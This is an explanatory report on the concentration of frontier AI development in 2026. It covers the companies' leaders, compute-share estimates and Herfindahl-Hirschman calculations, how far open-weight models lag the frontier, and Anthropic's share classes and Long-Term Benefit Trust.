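# Concentration of Frontier AI Development and the Public Accountability of Its Leaders

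## The companies, their leaders and the questions about them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is a company, or a division of one, that trains such models. Few exist because almost no organisation can gather the money, chips and specialist staff that training requires. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) wrote that a handful of laboratories in the United States and China dominate the field. Within each laboratory, one or two people whom no electorate or public authority chose make the largest decisions.

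### Who leads the frontier developers

Five developers under American ownership stood at the front in early December 2026.

| Developer | Chief executive of the company | Who runs the AI work | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Greg Brockman, president, runs daily operations | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Dario Amodei | Public benefit corporation |
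| Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai (Google and its parent, Alphabet) | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Division of a listed company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Listed company |
| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk | Michael Nicolls, senior vice president (as of May 2026) | Division of a listed company |

Several of these posts changed hands during the year. In August Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, would oversee the Gemini models and report to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of the division and chief scientist of Alphabet, and wrote that he wanted time for the big picture. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the change came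 when a flagship model was months behind schedule and the company had lost senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts may be true. Nobody now holds the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind.

Responsibilities at OpenAI shifted without a change in titles. In July, Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI* (2026), showed Brockman reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. By late August, Brockman was running the company day to day, according to a report in The Verge relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, though Altman was still chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) linked the shift to the company's preparations for a stock-market listing.

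Musk's AI company has had the most turbulent year. SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, but gave no date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). xAI had eleven co-founders besides Musk. Fortune (2026) counted nine departures by March, when Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around". All eleven had left by May, and *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) listed Nicolls, a SpaceX executive, as the person in charge.

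The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are young companies built around their founders. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and Yang Zhilin started Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, the same year. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, are large internet companies that train models as one of many businesses. Eddie Wu became Alibaba's chief executive in 2023, and Liang Rubo succeeded ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, in 2021. The Chinese state can press the head of a private company far more directly than Washington usually does, so it is harder to tell from a Chinese company's board and shareholders who makes its decisions.

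### What training takes and what leaders decide

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, engineers feed it a very large amount of text and other data. At each step the model predicts the next fragment, and a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make later predictions more accurate. Tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, repeat this for weeks or months. In the second stage, the developer trains the model on worked examples, human ratings and tasks whose answers a program can check, until it can follow instructions and handle long problems. Both stages use compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. The same chips can also serve paying customers, so someone has to decide how to divide a limited supply among research, training the next model and serving current customers.

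Deciding to train a model therefore largely means deciding to spend money. Zuckerberg and Wang have described on a podcast how a phone call between them led to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. In *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Witman (2026) put the resulting bet at more than $100 billion and reported that Meta's finance chief warned failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

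Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests each new version of Claude for the damage it could do, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most major developers have similar teams, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Test results alone seldom settle what a developer should do with a model. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team, pointed out that a capability useful for making a biological weapon is usually the same one that would speed up work on vaccines. Someone with authority therefore has to decide how much danger to accept for how much benefit.

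That person can release the model, hold it back while engineers add safeguards, or open it only to selected users. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, but held back the full model until November, citing the risk of misuse. A developer can also publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, as DeepSeek and other Chinese companies often do. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Delaying a release also has a drawback, because rivals keep releasing their own models.

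Leaders also choose their customers. Cursor (2026), the maker of a popular programming tool, announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it. OpenAI then said it would end programmers' access to its models through that tool on 12 November, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Cuts Cursor Off from its Models*, which relayed a CNBC report. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) noted, although both compete with its own AI division.

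American federal law leaves most of these choices to the companies and their leaders, who largely police themselves. When CBS News interviewed Amodei, Congress had passed no legislation requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, and it had still passed none by early December 2026.

### Boards, shareholders and legal forms

By law, a company's chief executive answers to the board of directors, which hires and dismisses chief executives and approves the most important decisions. The directors usually meet only a few times a year and depend on the executives for much of what they know. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on certain major steps, such as a merger. Each share normally carries one vote, but a company may issue some shares with extra votes, which lets some founders outvote people who own far more of the business.

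Directors and senior officers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the benefit of others instead of themselves. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the duty has two main parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their private interests ahead of the company's. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made in good faith and on reasonable information, even if it turned out badly. In an ordinary company, directors and officers owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a member of the public who fears the company's product has no claim under them.

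AI founders have chosen two other legal forms in the hope of limiting the influence of profit. One is the nonprofit, which has no owners, so no shareholders can vote out its directors. The directors must serve its stated purpose, and it may earn money but may not pay out its surplus to private persons. The main outside enforcer is a state attorney general.

A public benefit corporation has shareholders, but its charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. Delaware requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The statute sets no weights for these interests, and only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance them. The form therefore legally protects directors who choose to forgo some profit, but does little to make them do so. Jeff Dean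 left Google in August after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Nolan reported that Dean said working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls the public benefit corporation that now runs its business. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own, and Google could reorganize its leadership with two messages to staff.

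### How so few people came to lead the field

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, at a time when few researchers would admit to that goal. Google bought the company in 2014. Altman, Musk, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly out of concern that one corporation would own the technology.

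Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2019 Altman became chief executive, and OpenAI added a for-profit arm to raise the money that larger models required, beginning with $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei, who oversaw research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, to start Anthropic in 2021. According to CBS News, they say they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI.

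ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, turned a contest among researchers into a commercial one. In spring 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and Musk founded xAI the same year. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever, one of the directors behind the dismissal, left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Meta had run an AI laboratory since 2013, but in 2025 Zuckerberg rebuilt its effort around Wang, who came from the data-labelling company Scale AI.

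Most of the new rivals, then, were former colleagues of the people they set out to compete with. People continue to move between the companies. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported in August that Metz had gone from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Meta. Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. The number of companies has grown much faster than the group of people who found and lead them.

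"There's a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies", Amodei said on the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, Angelo reported. He added that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which had come about "almost by accident". He is partly right, since the table above would list other names if a few people had not met in 2015, or had not quarrelled later. But chance is a weaker explanation for why the group these leaders came from was so small. Musk and Zuckerberg already had fortunes and companies, and the rest had places in a small world of elite laboratories and willing investors.

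Amodei is also one of the beneficiaries. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse him of exaggerating AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He says that his concerns are genuine and that warning about risks is not in the company's commercial interest. Whatever his motives, the remark about randomness could still be true. If these leaders gained their positions largely by chance, there is no reason to assume they were selected for sound judgement or honesty.

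### Three questions that need separate answers

Compute, revenue and model rankings measure how concentrated frontier AI development is, but they don't determine whether that concentration is good or bad. Someone could find that a few companies control nearly all frontier development and still think this safer than having many developers race one another.

Even if there were fifty developers, the question of whether to examine their leaders as individuals would remain. The leaders have supplied part of the case for doing so. Hassabis wrote to staff in August that AGI felt close at hand and that getting the next steps right was critical. Wang warned in November that humanity may lose control of the technology, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*. People who describe their work this way can hardly dismiss all curiosity about their honesty and interests as idle.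 But they hold private rather than elected posts, and much of their lives has no bearing on how they use their power.

Another question is what would change if somebody else held the job. Institutional structure means the rules, incentives and divisions of power within which any leader must act. Discretion is the range of choices that rules, rivals and owners leave open. Replacing a leader who has little discretion changes little, and studying that leader's character is mostly wasted effort, but a great deal may depend on a leader with wide discretion.

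The events of 2026 do not settle whether individual leaders matter. When Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis, he inherited the same rivals and the same superior. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news, which suggests that investors think individuals count, but Dean's departure became public the same day, so the effects of the two announcements cannot be separated. OpenAI's break with Cursor is also hard to interpret. Musk had taken OpenAI to a jury trial earlier in the year, so the decision may have been personal, but many chief executives with no grudge would also decline to supply a product that a competitor had just bought.

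## How concentrated frontier AI development is

Concentration in AI can be measured by who owns the chips, who uses them, whose models are most capable, and who has the customers. A company can rank high on one measure and low on another. Oracle owns many AI chips but trains no leading model. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in early December 2026 but owns almost none of the hardware it uses. People who disagree about whether a few companies dominate the field are often using different measures.

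### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms. It doesn't measure how evenly that share is divided among them. The five-firm ratio is 71% whether five firms have about 14% each or one has 67% and the other four have 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) accounts for firms' relative size by adding up the squares of their percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms more weight, and a firm with 1% adds only one point. A market of equal firms scores 10,000 divided by the number of firms.

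American competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) when they review mergers. Under their 2023 guidelines, they consider a market with an HHI above 1,800 highly concentrated, and presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. The 1,800 threshold is a convention, which was 2,500 between 2010 and 2023, and exceeding it is not illegal. In February 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission told staff in a memo that the guidelines remained in effect, and the Justice Department agreed, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025).

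### Who owns the chips

Much of the public data on AI hardware comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated computing power. One of Google's recent TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, counts as about 2.3 H100s, though actual performance depends on the task.

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest American owners of data centres) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its first published estimates were about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the level is uncertain by several percentage points, but both versions show a rise.

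Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen over time. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers have estimated that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but closing the gap with the American hyperscalers would take millions.

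These numbers give a rough HHI for ownership. Google's quarter contributes 625 points, and Meta's share of roughly 10% adds another 100. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the rest of the five companies' 71% equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points. The true figure is higher because those three hold unequal shares and other owners hold the remaining 29%.

Few owners of AI chips publish how many they have, so Epoch AI infers the numbers. It starts from chip makers' revenue, uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's sales among the big customers, and checks the result against what those customers spend on equipment. It assigns each chip to one company, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centres.

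### How much compute the developers use

The number of chips a company owns can differ greatly from the compute it has for developing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, mostly from hyperscalers. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but use many of them to select ads and posts, and Google rents out others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The table lists these estimates and adds each developer's share of the five developers' combined compute, followed by its share of a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

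| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared | Share of the world | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
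| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total (before rounding) | 6.127 | | 100% | 2,219 | 38.3% | 325 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates differ in quality. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that figure into a chip count by assuming that the chips OpenAI added matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave almost the same result, 1.64 million.

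The figure for Anthropic's computing capacity comes from its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a surge in capacity late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo's estimate could be too high.

Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is the product of three numbers: the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned, the share of them that were operating (about 69%), and the share of those that DeepMind used (perhaps 46%). The last number involves what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork" and could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The Meta estimate has the same weakness. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because SpaceX has published details of its data centres near Memphis. The median for SpaceXAI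 is 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the announcement, a difference that would change the HHI by about eight points.

### Why the denominator decides the answer

Among the five developers alone, the HHI is about 2,220, above the 1,800 threshold. Most of that number comes from the decision to count five developers. Any group of five would exceed the threshold, because even five equal firms score 2,000. The differences in size between OpenAI and the rest add only about 220 points. Even with the largest errors the estimates' ranges allow, the index would lie between roughly 2,060 and 2,800.

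Counting more developers affects the conclusion more. Chinese companies have 5% of world compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. If four Chinese developers shared all of it equally, the group of nine developers would have an index of about 1,690 and would no longer count as highly concentrated.

The five hold an even smaller share of the world's AI compute, about 38% of 16 million H100-equivalents, and contribute 325 points to the index. The complete index must be higher because others use the remaining 62%, but it could not exceed about 970 if no other user was larger than OpenAI.

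The figure of 16 million is an assumption. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but new chips take time to install. If chips enter use one quarter after sale, 16 million were in operation, and if they take two quarters, 12 million were. The five developers' share is 31% of the 20 million total, which contributes about 210 points, and rises to 51% of the 12 million total, which contributes about 580. The 51% and 580 are too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from chips bought. On any of these totals, the five contribute far less than 1,800 points.

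Competition lawyers face the same problem when they define a market. They ask which products customers would switch to if one seller raised its price. Compute is an input to AI models, so the 1,800 threshold is only a point of comparison here. A better test of who controls the frontier is who could gather enough chips to train the next leading model. The world total of 16 million is too large a denominator because it includes small clusters at companies that will never pool them. But it also includes chips that their owners could redirect, as Meta did when it gave frontier models a higher priority in 2025. The best denominator is therefore the chips held by the five developers, plus those of a few large Chinese companies and the hyperscalers that could join them. By that standard, frontier development is concentrated, though less than the figure of 2,220 suggests.

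OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading buyers of compute, have been increasing their share of the world's total. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that if the two companies together held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. It called the calculation naive, and growth at that pace would eventually require more chips than the industry can make.

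The figures for the end of 2025 probably understate the largest users' share today, judging by spending plans and contracts for 2026. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of one data centre near Memphis and part of another. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October.

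### Why the field has so few leaders

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra set out the economics in a 2024 working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), which INET's *Neural Network Effects* summarises. They start with the fixed cost of training a model, which a developer pays once, however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion and serving one customer costs $10 a year, a developer with 10 million customers must collect $110 from each to break even in a year, while a developer with a billion customers needs only $11 from each. The larger developer can charge less than the smaller one, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model.

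These costs have risen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A newcomer also has to pay for the experiments that come before a successful training run. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute.

Korinek and Vipra assumed that running a finished model is relatively cheap, but this is less true now. By 2025 OpenAI was using about half of its compute to serve customers, and the cost of serving them grows with every new user. AI developers still benefit from economies of scale, but less than makers of ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

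Developers benefit from economies of scope as well as scale. A single model can edit prose, write programs and help with a medical diagnosis, so its developer recovers the training cost from many industries, while a company that builds a model for one industry has to recover the whole cost from that industry.

Some developers depend on cloud companies that also build their own models. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its Gemini models compete with Claude, and Amazon supplies Anthropic while training its own models. Korinek and Vipra warned that such companies could limit their rivals' access to compute. So far the cloud companies have mostly preferred to earn money by renting it to them, and OpenAI has reduced its reliance on Microsoft by signing contracts with Oracle, Amazon and Google. A chip shortage may be a greater risk to smaller developers than being refused access. The price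 of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thought that purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

Scarce talent has a mixed effect on concentration. Few people know how to build a leading model, and rich companies can outbid others for them. Meta spent about $15 billion on the deal that brought Alexandr Wang from Scale AI. But these people can still leave, and senior researchers left older companies to start several of those described in the previous section. Data scarcity more clearly favours incumbents, because developers have already used much of the public text on the internet, and companies with many users collect fresh material that outsiders cannot obtain.

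Korinek and Vipra also described "intelligence feedback loops", in which a strong model helps its developer's engineers write code and run experiments. This speeds up their research, so the next model arrives sooner and helps even more. A leading developer is more likely to extend its lead this way if it keeps its best model for its own staff, because offering it to the public gives competitors' engineers much the same help. Experiments also need chips, so companies that already have plenty of compute benefit most from faster research.

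When they wrote, these forces had not yet produced a monopoly. In October 2024 they counted 14 companies whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4, and competition was keeping prices close to the cost of running the models.

### How far behind the followers are

Model capability can't be divided into shares as a market can, so researchers usually measure how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. They take the best open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lag of 93 days on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days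 behind.

Such a gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Comparing models on the day of release avoids this problem. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind in July. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. Open models have kept up with a fast-moving frontier, but these figures show no steady trend towards overtaking it.

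Other measures put the gap at four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own capability index between January and May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

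The gap is wider in some skills than in others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for hacking and computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported a lag of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In front-end coding, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models when it came out in July. Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on results like that one, but Raschka's broader index shows the same model three months behind on release.

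All these comparisons use public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If so, the gap between what the leaders have and what others can download is larger than any of the figures above.

Chinese developers have kept pace with relatively little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about as well on Epoch AI's capabilities index as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than 80 times the roughly 6 × 10²⁴ used to train Kimi K2.5. It calls the Grok 4 estimate speculative, and neither estimate includes compute used for experiments. Even if the estimates are far off, reaching a given level of capability some months late seems to take far less compute than reaching it first.

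One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The new model picks up in weeks some of what the first developer spent heavily to discover. This narrows the leaders' advantage and makes their fixed costs harder to recover. But distillation requires a stronger model, so on its own it can bring a follower close to the leaders but not ahead of them. Published research and better training methods also help followers, and benchmark scores don't show how much each cause contributes.

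### New entrants, changes of leader and customers

The lead in frontier AI has changed often. Google overtook OpenAI for the top score on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. OpenAI retook the lead in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March, though most of the margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The record for largest AI data centre has also changed hands, and according to Epoch AI the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

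Such turnover keeps every company under competitive pressure, but it has taken place among the same three or four companies. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 onwards was American, and that the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

New companies do enter the field. xAI was less than three years old when it ranked fifth in compute at the end of 2025, which it could afford because its founder, Elon Musk, had access to capital. Z.ai, a Beijing company founded in 2019, is a better example of cheap entry. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, compared with about $4.5 billion for Anthropic, yet CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June 2026.

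Customers have not spread out across developers to the same degree. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $65 billion by August. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranked Anthropic first among business customers, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch AI agreed with that order but did not take the firm's percentages at face value. An HHI for customers would therefore suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

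The same article by Cloutier and colleagues also has the best evidence on the other side. In August, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. The comparison is a poor guide to revenue because it omits ChatGPT, uses figures from different months, and counts tokens from open models, which usually sell for less. It does show that many customers will accept a model slightly behind the best.

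They have only a few suppliers to choose from there as well. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. Its early entries come from Meta and the French company Mistral, and its 2026 entries all come from Z.ai and Moonshot. Amazon joined them with Ergo in December. None of these companies has to keep publishing its best work, and Alibaba, which releases the weights of many Qwen models, has not released those of Qwen3-Max.

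## Who controls the companies

Formal control is the legal power to elect or remove a company's directors or to decide its major votes. Effective control is the power to get one's way in practice. Different people can hold each. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, as was their legal right, but reversed the decision after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

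Formal control of a developer is relatively easy to trace by asking who can remove the chief executive, and who can remove those people in turn. At an ordinary listed company, the board can remove the chief executive, and the shareholders, many of them funds that invest other people's savings, can remove the board. At the frontier developers, outside shareholders can seldom decide anything, because founders hold most of the votes or a separate body picks the directors.

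### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's structure is the most elaborate. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced on the 20th that the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each had closed. American law requires a company to describe its governance to the Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, describes five classes of common stock, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, keeps the same terms.

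| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
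| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose members are Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Its number of votes adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the total vote on general matters. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes, so new stock cannot dilute its voting power on these matters.

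The seven founders own a much smaller share of the company than of its votes. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) put their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each and reported that 846.8 million shares came to about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% in August, a figure that may be more heavily rounded or older.) The founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through Class F and at least another five percentage points through their Class A shares.

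Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock. That would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still outvote everyone else on general matters.

Most of the founders must agree, however, on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, it follows the split among the Class A votes. With all seven in place, control takes four founders, so the two Amodeis would need two of the others. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, wrote that no one would be able to outvote Dario Amodei and the other six. That is right about general votes as long as the founders are united, but the Class F share carries no vote in the election of the trust's directors, who are the majority of the board.

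### The trust and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to make sure Anthropic balances profit against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The registration statement describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five seats are filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of the four made his name in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

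On paper, the trust could have Dario Amodei removed, because it can replace a majority of the board and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The founders' 50.1% cannot prevent either step. The trustees answer mostly to each other. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the company's account of the trust, which *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) quoted shortly before the listing.

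The trust has not always used the power it has. The board had seven seats in early October, and the trust had the right to fill four. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and five months later his seat was still empty. That left the trust without a majority, since it had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, including both Amodeis. The company's charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by choosing a director, so the vacancy is better evidence of how the trustees used their power than of how much they had.

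The trust's other powers are limited. Under the registration statement, the Class T share has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but if the trustees objected, they would normally have to work through the directors they had elected. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, suggests broader powers, describing a trust that can block important decisions.

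It is harder to establish whether anyone can overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter as it stood in October. The charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed that agreement and the founders' agreement with the SEC later that month.

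Delaware law gives the trust some protection. Directors have to approve a change to a company's charter before shareholders vote on it, and a class of stock normally gets a separate vote on any change that would harm its special rights. The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough by itself to remove the Class T share's power.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in September as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The summary of Class E on the registration statement's cover page is consistent with his reading but doesn't confirm it, because it mentions "certain limited matters" without listing them. Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a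 competitor, so the voters will tend to be people who are content with the company. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive against the directors. If Mowshowitz is right that employees can help overrule the trust, it would be weakest in a similar dispute.

Founder control has no end date, but the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Even then, outside shareholders would not control the board, because the trust would still elect most of it. The board would also be divided into three groups with three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only one group would face election each year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two annual meetings to replace a majority of such a board, even if the trust elected no directors.

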